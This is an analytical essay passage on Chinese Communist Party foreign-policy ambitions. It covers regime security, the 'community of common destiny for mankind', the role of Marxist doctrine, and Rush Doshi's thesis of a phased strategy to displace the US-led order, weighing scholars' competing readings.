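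A country can be a global leader without being a hegemon, and the Chinese wording describes a country in the leading position without claiming that it would command others. ChinaFile's *Where Is China's Foreign Policy Headed?* includes conflicting views on how much to read into the goal. One contributor thought it wrong to assume that China sought dominance in Asia, but allowed that dominance might come as a "collateral benefit" of becoming rich and strong. Another, who worked at the US National Intelligence University, thought the Party wanted far more than to be a regional power.

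### Regime security beyond China's borders

The Party thinks that many threats to its rule come from abroad. On April 22, 2013, the Central Committee's General Office circulated a notice on ideology, now known as Document No. 9. It warned officials against seven trends:

- Western constitutional democracy
- "universal values", meaning the claim that freedom and human rights apply to everyone
- civil society
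- neoliberal economics
- Western ideas of journalism
- "historical nihilism", which covers criticism of the Party's past
- doubts about whether China's reforms are still socialist

According to ChinaFile's full translation, *Document 9* (2013), the notice also accused Western embassies, consulates, media and non-governmental organizations of cultivating "anti-government forces" inside China.

ChinaFile's editors were confident that the notice was authentic but unsure whether it expressed the whole leadership's view or one faction's. According to the notice, the central leadership had approved it. Beijing's later actions also make the factional explanation unlikely. Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts* recounts that the veteran journalist Gao Yu, whom the authorities accused of leaking the notice, confessed on television to passing on what state media called a "highly confidential document".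 The General Office warned law teachers against Western "constitutional government" again in February 2023. The 2025 white paper still treats "universal values" as a cover for Western plans to divide China.

Document No. 9 is strong evidence of fear, because the Party wrote it for its own officials and had no reason to impress foreigners with it. Its instructions were to control the media, the internet and what officials and teachers could say, and did not include changing any foreign government. But because the Party blames foreign publishers and diplomats for its troubles, it also has a reason to act abroad.

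The Party has often punished foreign governments and companies over Tibet and Taiwan, and it did so before Xi took power. In late 2008 Beijing postponed a summit with the European Union because the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, planned to meet the Dalai Lama, Tibet's exiled spiritual leader. Under Xi the targets have included many private companies. In January 2018 Shanghai officials shut down the Chinese website of the hotel chain Marriott for a week because a customer survey had listed Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macau and Tibet as countries. Marriott also dismissed an employee in Nebraska who had "liked" a pro-Tibetan post from a company account. That April China's aviation regulator told 36 foreign airlines to stop presenting Taiwan as a country. The White House called the demand "Orwellian nonsense", but by the end of July the big American carriers had removed Taiwan's name from beside its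 airports.

There were similar episodes over Hong Kong and Xinjiang. Chinese state television stopped showing American professional basketball for about a year after a Houston team executive posted a message supporting Hong Kong's protesters in October 2019. In March 2021 Chinese online retailers removed the clothing company H&M's products because it had expressed concern about forced labor in Xinjiang. Beijing has also pressured governments. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office with "Taiwanese" in its name in November 2021, Beijing downgraded relations, and Lithuanian exporters found that Chinese customs would not clear their goods.

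Exiles have less protection than companies or governments. Hong Kong's national security law of June 2020 covers offenses committed outside the city by people who do not live there. In July 2023 the Hong Kong police offered rewards of HK$1 million, about US$128,000, for each of eight activists living in the United States, Britain and Australia. In 2025 they charged the father of Anna Kwok, one of the eight, with trying to handle her financial assets.

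One of these disputes also tested how the Party ranks its interests. Feng Zhaokui, a Chinese scholar, noted in *What Are China's Core Interests?* (2014) that core interests can interfere with one another. In December 2020 Beijing and the European Union agreed in principle on an investment treaty after seven years of talks. The following March the EU sanctioned four Xinjiang officials, and Beijing retaliated the same day by sanctioning European legislators and researchers. The European Parliament then froze the treaty. Beijing may have misjudged the reaction, but it took a serious economic risk to punish criticism of its rule in Xinjiang.

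In most of these cases Beijing wanted foreigners to change a label, stay silent or avoid a meeting. It did not ask Lithuania to become a one-party state. The demands covered few subjects but applied to people all over the world, including a hotel employee in Nebraska. The Party already tries to set rules for everyone on those subjects, and regime security is enough to explain why.

### Is the list a boundary?

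Pekingnology makes the best argument for treating the list as a boundary. It argues that China is prepared to coerce others over a narrow set of core interests, and that its peaceful message about everything else counts as evidence whether or not it is sincere. Analysts should therefore ask whether China's growing power has added to these interests or only led Beijing to enforce them harder. On the named territories, the evidence favors harder enforcement. Chinese officials have also accompanied the list with denials of wider ambitions. Dai called the idea that China wanted to replace the United States "simply a myth", and the 2011 white paper rejected regional hegemony.

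The Party's list of interests it will never trade away does not show what else it wants. According to the South China Morning Post's *Decoding the deliberate ambiguity of China's expanding core interests*, China roughly sorts its national interests into core, important and secondary ones. Primacy in Asia could be an important interest, which Beijing would pursue when the sacrifices were acceptable and set aside when they were not. The Party does have aims beyond the list, since Xi promised international influence, which is not a core interest, in a congress report as part of the goal for 2049. A reader of Pekingnology objected that openly aggressive powers have often spoken mostly of recovering lost territory and reuniting their people.

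The economic interests on the list can also be interpreted broadly. *The Defensive Aggressor* (Chan 2026) describes a dispute over ports at the Panama Canal that did not involve Taiwan, Tibet or Xinjiang. After American pressure led to the removal of a Hong Kong company that ran the ports, Beijing summoned executives of Maersk and MSC, the two shipping companies that temporarily took over. Chan, one of Kang's co-authors on *What Does China Want?*, argues that China's aims have stayed the same since 1949 and that Beijing was protecting its trade routes. She accepts that the rest of the world saw coercion. If protecting trade routes counts as defending China's development, the list can cover ports in Panama.

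In the ChinaFile discussion, one contributor argued that none of the Party's known goals required regional or global preeminence, because a balance of power and mutual reassurance could protect them. He thought this could change if Chinese leaders concluded that other great powers saw blocking China's goals as essential to their own security. The 2025 white paper comes close to that conclusion when it claims that "anti-China forces in the West" are making every effort to encircle and undermine the country.

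## Does the Party's Marxism-Leninism commit it to changing the world?

A government of any ideology could want to stay in power and make its country great. The Party also holds a theory of history that applies to every country, and its constitution calls communism its "highest ideal and ultimate goal". If its leaders believe the theory, they may have a reason to change the world that has little to do with fear of foreign subversion or national pride.

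### A history with an ending

Karl Marx held that the way people produce what they live on shapes their laws, politics and ideas. As techniques improve, production outgrows the existing system of ownership, and a new kind of society replaces the old one, as capitalism replaced feudalism. Marx expected capitalism to fail too, because large numbers of workers cooperate to produce goods that a few private owners control, and he thought this conflict would produce ever worse crises. Socialism, with public ownership, would come next, and eventually communism, a society without classes. This theory, which Marxists call historical materialism, is teleological, meaning that it gives history a direction and an end point.

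Lenin added a party that claims to understand these laws and therefore to have the right to rule alone. The Chinese Party says China is still in the "primary stage" of socialism, a long period in which the country needs markets and private firms to build up production.

Marxism-Leninism predicts that capitalism will give way to communism everywhere. Lenin and Mao thought revolutionaries had to help bring this about, but someone who expects capitalism to collapse from its own defects can also wait. So even a sincere Marxist in Beijing need not want to overturn foreign governments.

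### Four passages

On January 5, 2013, seven weeks after he became general secretary, Xi gave a closed-door speech to the new Central Committee. In the official English version, *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (Xi 2024), he endorses the view that "capitalism is doomed to failure and socialism will prevail" and calls the trend irreversible. The Party first published only a short extract. *Qiushi* printed a much longer text on April 1, 2019, according to The Scholar's Stage's *Xi Jinping Explains His Political Philosophy*, and outsiders do not know what its editors changed.

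Xi is more cautious in the sentences around it. He expects a long and tortuous process, tells officials to understand capitalism's ability to correct itself, and wants them to prepare for cooperation as well as rivalry. He quotes Deng's estimate that consolidating socialism would take a dozen generations (three centuries, at twenty-five years each) or even several dozen. He also says that no path of development suits every country.

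Xi then tells officials to concentrate on China's own development to prepare for the future, and the translations differ over what he hopes to gain. *Xi Jinping in Translation* (Palladium, 2019), by the writer Tanner Greer, says that China will "have the dominant position", while the official English version says "win the competitive edge". The Chinese word is *youshi*, or "advantage". Xi uses the same word a few sentences earlier for the West's lead in the economy, technology and military power, where the official version says that Western countries will "dominate". He hopes for roughly the lead that he thinks the West has now, which is a large ambition but doesn't amount to giving other countries orders.

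Xi's October 2017 report to the Party congress, *Report at 2017 19th Party Congress* (Xi 2017), was more outward-looking. He presented Chinese socialism as "a new option for other countries and nations" that want to develop faster while keeping their independence, though he did not ask those countries to adopt one-party rule. He also said the new era would see China "moving closer to center stage"; in the Chinese text, this is the center of the *world* stage. He repeated that China was still a developing country in the primary stage of socialism.

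In a speech on May 4, 2018, for the 200th anniversary of Marx's birth, Xi said that Marx had revealed an "inexorable trend" toward communism, and that socialism's setbacks had not changed the overall direction of human development (*Xi on Marx*, 2018, English text). He also discussed "world history", Marx and Engels' idea that trade and the division of labor would break down the isolation of nations. They thought this would prepare the way for an international revolution. Xi took it to mean that countries depend on one another, so China should cooperate with them and build his community of common destiny. *A Global Community with a Shared Future from a Macro-Historical Perspective* (Yu, 2021), a *Qiushi* article, treats Xi's community as a further step in Marx's theory. Xi also said that socialism has no single "orthodox, immutable version", and he ended by hoping that the society Marx and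 Engels foresaw would unfold "across China".

On July 1, 2021, the Party's centenary, Xi said that China had created a "new form of human civilization" (*renlei wenming xin xingtai*). The official English text, *Speech at a Ceremony Marking the Centenary of the Communist Party of China* (Xi 2021), translates this as "a new model for human advancement". The translation is awkward for a Party that denies exporting a model, because a model is something to copy, whereas a new form of civilization can exist beside others. In the same speech Xi rejected "sanctimonious preaching" from foreigners. That November the Central Committee declared in a resolution that the worldwide contest between socialism and capitalism had shifted in socialism's favor.

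### The universalist reading

Daniel Tobin, of the US National Intelligence University, has made the fullest case that these passages describe a global ambition. He presented it in testimony to a congressional commission in 2020, which the Washington think tank CSIS published as *How Xi Jinping's "New Era" Should Have Ended U.S. Debate on Beijing's Ambitions*, and extended it in a later essay for The Asan Forum, *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping's "New Era"*.

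Tobin thinks China's leaders set targets decades ahead and have pursued the same goal since Mao, and that Western scholars have wrongly pictured them as reacting to one domestic crisis after another to stay in power. In 1956 Mao said that China should overtake the United States within fifty years or be "read off the face of the earth", and an official study guide to Xi's ideas published in 2021 still alludes to the line. He thinks the leaders between Mao and Xi took a modest tone out of prudence, because China was weak.

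Tobin argues that the Party uses socialism to restore China's power, and that relying on it has two consequences abroad. An international order that favors democracy threatens the Party, so the Party wants different rules. The Party also wants the world to credit China's success to its system, so it would not be satisfied if other countries merely tolerated that system. Unlike the Cold War, Tobin adds, the rivalry takes place in one connected economy, so the two sides can't retreat into separate camps and compare results. He expects China's prestige and the benefits of connection with it to lead other countries to adopt Chinese practices piece by piece, but he does not expect Beijing to install communist governments.

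Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, puts more weight on Xi's personal beliefs. In his 2024 book *On Xi Jinping*, he argues that Xi has moved Chinese politics to the Leninist left, the economy to the Marxist left and foreign policy to the nationalist right. He calls the mixture "Marxist nationalism" and thinks historical materialism gives Xi confidence that events are moving in his favor.

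Rudd also argues that changes in doctrine come before changes in policy. At the 2017 congress, Xi redefined China's "principal contradiction", the Marxist term for the main problem a government must solve, as the gap between "unbalanced and inadequate development" and people's desire for a better life. A campaign for "common prosperity" and a crackdown on large technology companies followed within a few years. This is good evidence that doctrine matters inside China. In a note to the Asan Forum essay, Tobin complains that Rudd treats the "new era" mainly as a matter of domestic problems and policy changes.

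Tobin's evidence is authoritative, because it comes mostly from congress reports and resolutions, but the last step of his argument is weaker. If socialism is a tool for making China great, the Party can be satisfied when foreigners admire China and leave its system alone, and it need not care how Zambia governs itself. In 2020 Tobin also emphasized the phrase "the dominant position", which comes from Greer's translation. His later essay quotes the milder official English.

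His argument about the mid-century goal is stronger. Beijing already regards China as the world's second most powerful country, and he doubts that it would work for decades only to remain second. That is a reason to expect China to try to become the most powerful, though a nationalist government with no interest in Marx might try to do the same.

### Doctrine for officials

Much of the 2013 speech concerns the loyalty of Chinese officials. Xi says the Soviet Union collapsed partly because its Communist Party repudiated Lenin and Stalin, after which party organizations stopped working and the army stopped obeying the party. He judges an official's communist conviction by whether the official serves the people, accepts hardship first, works honestly and would die for the cause. In the introduction to his translation, Greer portrays Xi as worried that his generation will not make the sacrifices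 its parents made. Greer also notes that Xi offers little Marxist argument for his claims.

Timothy Heath, an American specialist on the Party whom Palladium quotes, says the Party uses its jargon to give officials policy directions. It used the phrase "socialist harmonious society", for example, to tell them to work on health care, pensions and education. Heath says that most Chinese people make fun of such language, and that the Party does not much mind as long as officials know how to turn it into policy. If he is right, doctrine can direct what the state does even when few people believe it, so showing that the ideology is a ritual does not show that it is harmless.

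Nationalism can explain much of the rest. In *Ideology in the Era of Xi Jinping*, Brown and Bērziņa-Čerenkova (2018) find that Maoism largely died out as a mass force after 1978, and that the ideology that survives among the elite ties the Party to prosperity and national rejuvenation.

In *Authors' Response*, a reply to reviewers of their book on Xi's political thought, Tsang and Cheung take Xi's spending as a sign that his commitment to socialism is limited. A revived Leninist state could redistribute wealth if its leader wanted to, but Xi has left the welfare system largely unreformed while spending heavily on new technologies. They conclude that he cares most about his own hold on power, even more than about rejuvenation. But they also think he wants to transform the international order from within by 2049 or 2050, so much of the ambition remains even if his motive is nationalist rather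 than Marxist.

Xi promised a meeting of foreign political parties in Beijing on December 1, 2017, that China would neither import foreign models nor export its own, according to Belt and Road Portal's *Xi calls on world political parties to build community with shared future for mankind* (2017), a report on a Chinese government website. Such a promise is easy to make to a foreign audience, so it is weak evidence of what the Party intends.

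Xi's closed-door speech of February 2023 is better evidence. In the translation that The Asan Forum essay quotes, he says that China has never intended to export its modernization or "the so-called 'Chinese model'", but that its example will "inevitably serve as a reference" for some developing countries. The Party's editors may have softened the text, but it would be odd for Xi to tell officials this if he wanted them to spread the system abroad.

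### When China did export revolution

Under Mao, the Party exported its ideology by supporting revolutions abroad. In the early 1950s Chinese advisers and artillery helped Vietnam's communists defeat France. In 1965 Lin Biao, Mao's defense minister, published an essay that compared North America and Western Europe to cities, and Asia, Africa and Latin America to the countryside around them. He wrote that revolutionaries would encircle the world's cities, as the Party had once encircled China's. Beijing armed or trained communist insurgents in Burma, Thailand and Malaya, as well as guerrillas fighting colonial rule in Africa. From 1969 a radio station in Hunan province broadcast on behalf of the Malayan insurgents.

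Even then, state interests could override doctrine. When young Marxists rebelled against the government of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, in 1971, Premier Zhou Enlai sided with the government and offered it a loan. After 1978 Deng wanted good relations with Southeast Asian governments, partly to isolate Vietnam, and Chinese help for insurgents dwindled. Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, pressed him about the broadcasts, and the Hunan station closed in 1981. When Maoist rebels fought Nepal's monarchy between 1996 and 2006, Beijing disowned them and in 2005 supplied weapons to the king's government.

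Marxism-Leninism was China's official ideology in both 1965, when China supported revolutions abroad, and 2005, when it opposed one, so ideology alone cannot explain the change. Weakness cannot explain it either, because China was far poorer when it was arming insurgents. More likely, Deng and his successors judged revolution abroad to be bad for China. A future leader could judge differently, but so far Xi has not. Tobin himself accepts that China is not exporting violent revolution as it did under Mao.

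### Telling belief from ritual

Ceylon and Nepal are informative because doctrine and interest conflicted there. Leaders who put the worldwide victory of socialism first would sometimes favor communist parties over more useful partners, and would fund parties with no prospect of governing soon.

The Party's foreign contacts do not follow this pattern. By 2017 it was in regular touch with more than 400 parties and organizations in about 160 countries and regions. Guests from nearly 300 of them attended a meeting that December, and China Change's *Do We, the World's Political Parties, Know That We Have Issued an Initiative* (2017), a critical account, cites a list that includes Vietnam's communists, the US Republican Party and Britain's Conservatives. Xi offered to invite 15,000 members of foreign parties to China over five years. That averages 3,000 a year, or seven or eight from each party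 or organization it was in touch with.

The program did have ideological content. Some guests visited the Central Party School, which trains senior Chinese officials, and African delegates had their own seminar on the role of political parties. The closing declaration, the "Beijing Initiative", was issued in the name of all the delegates. According to its official text, Xinhua's *中国共产党与世界政党高层对话会北京倡议* (2017), the sessions covered Xi Jinping Thought and how to strengthen a party.

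The clearest case of exported training is the Mwalimu Julius Nyerere Leadership School in Tanzania, which the Party paid about $40 million to build. It opened in 2022 and serves the parties that led the liberation struggles in six southern African countries. The news site Axios reported in 2023 that Chinese instructors there taught that the ruling party should stand above the government and the courts. Two of the six parties, those of Mozambique and Zimbabwe, had received Chinese help as guerrilla movements in Mao's time.

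The school does export part of Leninism, the methods one party uses to control a state. Citizens who want to vote such a party out have reason to object. But its students come from established parties friendly to Beijing, and the reported lesson was about control, not abolishing capitalism. Exporting these methods would also benefit a Party concerned with its own security, since governments that rule similarly are less likely to lecture it about democracy.

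There is no good evidence that Beijing now funds or arms communist parties trying to overthrow their governments, or that it makes one-party rule a condition of good relations. It does require every government that wants diplomatic relations to recognize Beijing instead of Taipei.

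## What does "a community of common destiny for mankind" mean?

Besides recognition, Beijing wants its partners to endorse *renlei mingyun gongtongti*, "a community of common destiny for mankind". Official translators now write "a community with a shared future", which sounds less fatalistic, but the Chinese words are the same. In 2018 Yang Jiechi, then China's top diplomat, wrote that building this community was the overall goal of China's foreign policy. It is the closest the Party has come in its publications to describing the world it wants, though analysts disagree about how much content the phrase has.

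### From the Taiwan Strait to the constitution

Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, used the phrase before him. Hu applied it in 2007 to the two sides of the Taiwan Strait, and later to China and its neighbors, according to Liza Tobin's *Xi's Vision for Transforming Global Governance* (2018). His report to the Party congress in November 2012 extended it to humanity, in a passage on respecting other countries' legitimate concerns while pursuing one's own.

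Xi used the phrase in Moscow in March 2013, on his first foreign trip as president. At the United Nations in September 2015 he divided the community into politics, security, development, culture and the environment, and in Geneva in January 2017 he set a goal for each. Even this list came from Hu, whom Rolland (2020) quotes in *China's Vision for a New World Order* setting out the same five parts in 2009 under the name "harmonious world".

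Under Xi the phrase has gained much more official weight. The Party wrote it into its constitution in October 2017, and the legislature added it to the state constitution the following March. *A Global Community of Shared Future*, a 2023 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, explained it at length. That December, at the Party's first central conference on foreign affairs in five years, the leaders called the community a "noble goal" of Chinese diplomacy. They named three of Xi's global initiatives as its strategic guidance and the Belt and Road as its platform for action.

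The Party's October 2025 proposals for the current five-year plan covered the community of common destiny in chapter 60 of 61. The plan itself covers it in chapter 24 of 62, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Decoding China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), and the institute interprets the move as a dramatic rise in priority. It may mean less than that, because a chapter's position also depends on how the drafters group subjects.

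### What Beijing asks for

Few governments would object to most of the 2023 white paper, which promises peace, shared prosperity and care for nature. The contentious requests take up a small part of it.

One principle is sovereign equality, the idea that countries with different political systems should coexist and that none has the right to dominate global affairs or dictate another's future. Chinese officials call this the "democratization" of international relations, by which they mean that every government should have a say, however it treats its own citizens.

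Another is "partnership rather than alliance", together with an end to exclusive blocs. Beijing would give up very little under this. China has one treaty ally, North Korea, while the United States has dozens, and US forces in East Asia operate largely from allies' territory.

The third concerns rights. In the white paper, the government rejects "universal values" defined by a few Western countries. Chinese officials instead offer "common values" of humanity, which also include democracy and freedom. The difference is that Beijing would let each country judge by its own circumstances whether it has them, or, as Yan and Sun put it, apply varying standards to the legitimacy of different governing models. Beijing also promotes a "right to development", which puts economic progress for the many above the individual's civil and political rights, according to Carr and Köhler's *Pole Positioning*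 (2025).

Finally, Beijing wants the United Nations at the center of world politics, with all countries writing the rules together. This is in tension with China's own privileges. Fravel (2025), in *China*, describes a Chinese vision in which a state's influence should match its capabilities, so that the strongest states enjoy special prerogatives. China already has such prerogatives on the Security Council, where it holds a permanent seat and a veto. Carr and Köhler note that it has blocked serious attempts to reform the Council, although reform would give more say to the developing countries China claims to speak for.

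### The four global initiatives

*Why President Xi's vision matters for a changing world* (Mwangi, 2026), a column for the state news agency Xinhua, presents Xi's initiatives as answers to four weaknesses in the present order. Each initiative has a concept or slogan and some activity under its name.

| Initiative | Launched | Official purpose | What has followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Development | September 2021 | Speed up progress on the UN's development goals | A $4 billion fund and a "group of friends" of more than 80 countries at the UN |
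| Global Security | April 2022 | Settle disputes by dialogue, without blocs | Mediation between Saudi Arabia and Iran; training for foreign police and security officials |
| Global Civilization | March 2023 | Respect different civilizations and their values | Exchanges between political parties; a UN day for dialogue among civilizations |
| Global Governance | September 2025 | Give states an equal part in making rules | A forum in Xiong'an, near Beijing, in October 2026 |

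The development initiative has the most money behind it, but $3 billion of the $4 billion had already been committed to an existing fund for poorer countries.

The security initiative's best-known success came in March 2023, when Saudi Arabia and Iran agreed in Beijing to restore diplomatic relations. Iraq and Oman had hosted two years of talks between them before China brokered the final agreement. China did not promise to defend either country or to punish a breach. The initiative also calls on states to take every country's "legitimate security concerns" seriously. Kewalramani points out in *China's Vision for World Order* that Beijing applies this principle to Russia's complaints about NATO, which weakens Ukraine's right to choose its own allies.

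Tsang and Cheung, in *CLM Insights Interview with Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung*, read Xi's civilization initiative as a reassurance to autocrats that, with Chinese support, they can stop other powers from imposing democracy on them.

The governance initiative is too new to have done much. Its concept paper denies any wish "to overturn the existing international order" or to build another framework outside it. Xinhua's *Reading Xi's vision for global governance through metaphors* (2026) reports that at the 2026 BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi compared a world without rules to a crossroads without traffic lights. He has also objected to the strongest countries dictating the rules.

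### Slogan, shield, network or hegemony?

One view is that the phrase is an empty diplomatic slogan. *Xi Jinping thought and China's future foreign policy*, published by the Finnish Institute of International Affairs soon after the 2017 congress, came close to this view. It found no concrete sign of the community on a global scale, though it did see a regional one forming in Central and Southeast Asia. More recently, Leonard (2026) finds that Chinese scholars expect a long period of disorder and tend not to work out what a China-led order would look like.

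But a vague slogan can still have effects. Crisis Group reads Xi's slogans as calls for the bureaucracy to propose concrete steps toward them, much as Heath reads the Party's domestic jargon. Officials have since produced funds, forums and dozens of joint statements. The Finnish institute's judgment was fair at the time but is now out of date.

On the defensive reading, the community of common destiny is meant to protect the Party. Jessica Chen Weiss made the best-known case for this reading in a 2019 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "A World Safe for Autocracy". She argued that Beijing was not trying to spread its system, but that its efforts to protect the Party abroad helped other authoritarian governments.

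Rolland, a French specialist, reaches a more alarming conclusion than Weiss but provides some of the best evidence for Weiss's view. She finds that nearly all five parts of Xi's idea reflect the Party's own needs. In her reading, the calls for partnerships come from fear of American alliances. "Respect for civilizations" means that nobody should try to change an undemocratic government, and an "open" world economy is one that buys Chinese goods while Beijing keeps the right to restrict access to its own market.

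Liza Tobin, by contrast, thinks the Party wants to lead. She expects that if Xi succeeds, a global network of partnerships centered on China will replace the American system of alliances, and the world will regard Chinese authoritarianism as a superior alternative to electoral democracy. As part of her evidence, she notes that Chinese leaders used to say China should "actively participate" in reforming global governance, but in June 2018 Xi told his diplomats to "take an active part in leading" it.

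She also shows that China can use a partnership to apply pressure. Beijing had been courting London with talk of a "Golden Era". But after a British warship sailed near the Chinese-held Paracel Islands in the South China Sea in September 2018, the state-run *China Daily* warned that Britain could lose a trade deal over such behavior.

The trouble with this reading is that the United States promises to defend its allies, while China makes no such promise to its partners. A network of partners could therefore replace the alliances only if the allies stopped wanting protection. Beijing might bring that about by making them doubt Washington, but it hasn't offered a substitute. The Economist's *Xi Jinping's anti-America summit*, on the 2025 Tianjin gathering where Xi launched the governance initiative, called the group that met there a far cry from a NATO-style alliance and judged that few Asian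 countries want China to run the region.

Rolland concludes that Chinese elites want a "partial, loose, and malleable hegemony". It would be partial because it would cover a sphere of influence, mostly in the developing world, and loose because Beijing would not control foreign governments directly. It would be malleable because any country could belong, near or far, democratic or not, as long as it respected China's primacy. She draws this from Chinese scholars as well as official texts, and acknowledges that it is hard to tell which scholars matter. In a shorter paper that October, she added that the partial order could be a step toward full hegemony if China had the means and no rival power stood in the way.

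Brands, in *What Does China Really Want?*, cites both women as evidence that Beijing seeks global power and perhaps global primacy. Their work supports the claim about power better than the one about primacy, since Rolland distinguishes partial hegemony from an ambition to "rule the world". Brands also relies on "the dominant position", the stronger of the two translations of Xi's 2013 speech.

The newest version of the argument adds Taiwan. Tsang (2026), in *What the West fails to grasp about China's strategy*, argues that Xi means to forge the common destiny by winning over the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) and taking Taiwan. In the interview with Cheung, he says that support from the developing world would let China remake the international order from inside the UN, and that taking Taiwan would show that America could no longer stop China. The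 result would be a version of *tianxia* in which other countries look up to China without China having to police them, which is close to Friedman's "preeminence".

Tsang and Cheung, who rank Xi's hold on power above his other aims, think preeminence would be enough for him because nobody could then challenge the Party's system. So the hegemonic and defensive readings can share a motive. The weakest step in Tsang and Cheung's argument is the link to *tianxia*, which rests on how they think Xi understands an ancient idea. *Xi Jinping's plan for a China-centric world order* (Hindustan Times, November 2026) takes a similar view and warns that the phrase sounds soft but is "backed by muscle".

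### What governments sign

Kewalramani reports that, by the Chinese government's count, more than 40 countries and regional organizations have joined it in building communities of common destiny. Laos signed the first action plan in 2019. Thailand agreed to work toward a community with China in November 2022, Vietnam in December 2023 and Serbia in May 2024. In September 2024, African leaders in Beijing endorsed an "all-weather" version for the whole continent.

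Thailand remains a treaty ally of the United States. Vietnam raised its relations with Washington to the highest level three months before it signed with Beijing, and the Vietnamese text speaks of "sharing a future" and avoids the word for destiny. If Beijing meant the community to be a bloc that excluded the United States, it would not have accepted these members on these terms, unless it was prepared to wait a very long time.

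The statements usually commit the partner to the one-China principle, often to one or more of Xi's initiatives, and sometimes to opposing the use of human rights as a pretext for interference. The African leaders went further and supported "all efforts" by China to achieve reunification, without the word "peaceful". CSIS's *Understanding Global South Perspectives on Taiwan* also describes increasing support for Beijing's position among developing countries. Tsang and Cheung say autocrats give up essentially nothing by granting such requests. That is true for a government in Africa today, but it would be less true in a war over Taiwan, when Beijing could cite the signed statements to argue against sanctions.

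None of this requires a partner to copy China's institutions or to obey it on other matters. Partners do show what Rolland calls "deference," but so far mainly on subjects the Party has always been sensitive about.

### China at the United Nations

Chinese diplomats have worked hard to get the phrase into UN documents. Rolland counted five resolutions that contained it between March 2017 and the end of 2019, including a Security Council resolution on Afghanistan. In March 2018 the Human Rights Council adopted a Chinese text on "mutually beneficial cooperation" by 28 votes to 1, with the United States opposed and 17 abstentions. Chinese media present such votes as proof that the world accepts Xi's idea, though the phrase creates no duties.

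Other governments have since grown warier. In June 2020, while UN members were negotiating a declaration for the organization's 75th anniversary, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India objected to the phrase "shared vision of a common future" because it sounded like the Party's slogan, and the drafters replaced it.

China's conduct on human rights supports Weiss. In October 2019, 54 countries backed a statement praising its policies in Xinjiang, and 23 criticized them. Three years later, China and its supporters defeated a proposal in the Human Rights Council merely to debate a UN report that had found possible crimes against humanity there, by 19 votes to 17 with 11 abstentions. The Diplomat's *What China Wants With Global Governance* also cites research by Hyunkyu Kim and Sanghoon Park, who found that members of China-led organizations tend to use kinder language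 in the UN's human-rights reviews. The researchers could not easily rule out that governments that were already friendlier are the ones that join.

China's record on peace and security looks much less like a bid for control. China pays about a fifth of the UN's regular budget and sends peacekeepers, but according to The Diplomat it avoids leading on key resolutions, and no Chinese national has held a top UN security post. It usually casts its vetoes jointly with Russia. When it has vetoed alone, it has tended to do so over its own direct interests. In 1997 and 1999, it blocked UN missions in Guatemala and Macedonia, which both had diplomatic relations with Taiwan.

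Ukraine has been the hardest test of Beijing's stated commitment to sovereignty. In October 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 143 to 5 to condemn Russia's attempt to annex four Ukrainian regions. China abstained, though a government that put territorial integrity first would have voted with the majority. China had no territory at stake in Ukraine, but it wanted to keep Russia as a partner. For a small country with a strong neighbor, that abstention is better evidence of what the community would be worth than anything in the white paper.

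## Is there a phased plan to displace the American-led order?

A government can describe a future world, as the Party does with its community of common destiny, without having a plan to reach it. Rush Doshi (2021), who later worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House, argues in *The Long Game* that the Party does have a plan, and that since 1989 it has pursued three strategies in turn to displace the United States, first in Asia and now worldwide.

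### Blunting, building, expanding

In Doshi's account, a leading state gets others to comply through three "forms of control": force, incentives such as trade or protection, and their acceptance of its right to lead. A rising state first weakens the leader's control over it, because it cannot build an order while the leader can stop it. Doshi calls this blunting. The rising state then acquires the same forms of control over its neighbors, which he calls building. Expansion means doing both globally.

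A rising state's choice of strategy depends on how much stronger the leader is and how threatening it looks. In the 1980s the United States was far stronger than China but was also its partner against the Soviet Union, so Beijing accommodated it. Beijing turned to blunting when the United States began to look threatening, and to building when the gap in power seemed to narrow.

Doshi defines a grand strategy as a state's theory of how to reach its objectives, pursued deliberately and coordinated across military, economic and political means. He thinks most great powers have never had one. To show that China does, he looks for three kinds of evidence: strategic ideas in authoritative texts, institutions that can coordinate the work, and conduct that matches the ideas. He gathered leaders' memoirs, biographies and daily records from libraries, bookstores in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Chinese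 online shops. The Party ranks its instructions, from highest to lowest, as "line", "guideline" and "policy", and Doshi looks for signs of a new strategy in changes to the top strategic guideline. The coordinating institution is the Party, which can direct the army, the ministries and the diplomats together.

| | Blunting, 1989–2008 | Building, 2008–2016 | Expansion, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
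| Trigger | Tiananmen, the Gulf War, the Soviet collapse | The global financial crisis | Brexit and Trump's election, then the pandemic |
| Party phrase | "Hide capabilities and bide time" | "Actively accomplish something" | "Great changes unseen in a century" |
| Military | Mines, missiles and submarines | Aircraft carriers, large surface ships, marines, first overseas bases | A force able to operate in most regions |
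| Political | Joining Asian organizations and slowing them down | Founding or upgrading organizations, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | Leading global bodies, splitting Western alliances |
| Economic | Securing permanent access to the American market | The Belt and Road, sanctions on neighbors | Leading in AI and other new technologies, weakening the dollar's advantages |

The first set of triggers came within about two years. In 1989 the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square, and Party leaders concluded that American values could bring them down. In 1991 American forces quickly destroyed an Iraqi army whose weapons resembled China's. The Soviet collapse then removed the common enemy of Beijing and Washington.

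Doshi expects that if the second strategy succeeded completely, American forces would leave Japan and South Korea, the alliances would end, the US Navy would withdraw from the western Pacific, and China's neighbors would defer to Beijing. The global order he outlines is looser, combining dominance in Asia with the "partial hegemony" that Rolland describes, which might later spread to the industrial countries.

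The third phase rests on a different kind of evidence. Doshi infers it from speeches and describes much of it as what Beijing *would* do. In the transcript of the launch event, Brookings' *The Long Game* (2021), he acknowledges that there had been no equally clean change of guideline, and speaks of "this third phase, if it can be said to exist". He relies instead on the "great changes" phrase. In 1872 the Qing official Li Hongzhang, who wanted money for shipbuilding, wrote of great changes not seen in three thousand years, meaning the forces overwhelming China. Doshi thinks Xi has reversed the meaning and now presents the changes as China's opportunity.

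### What Deng's maxim meant

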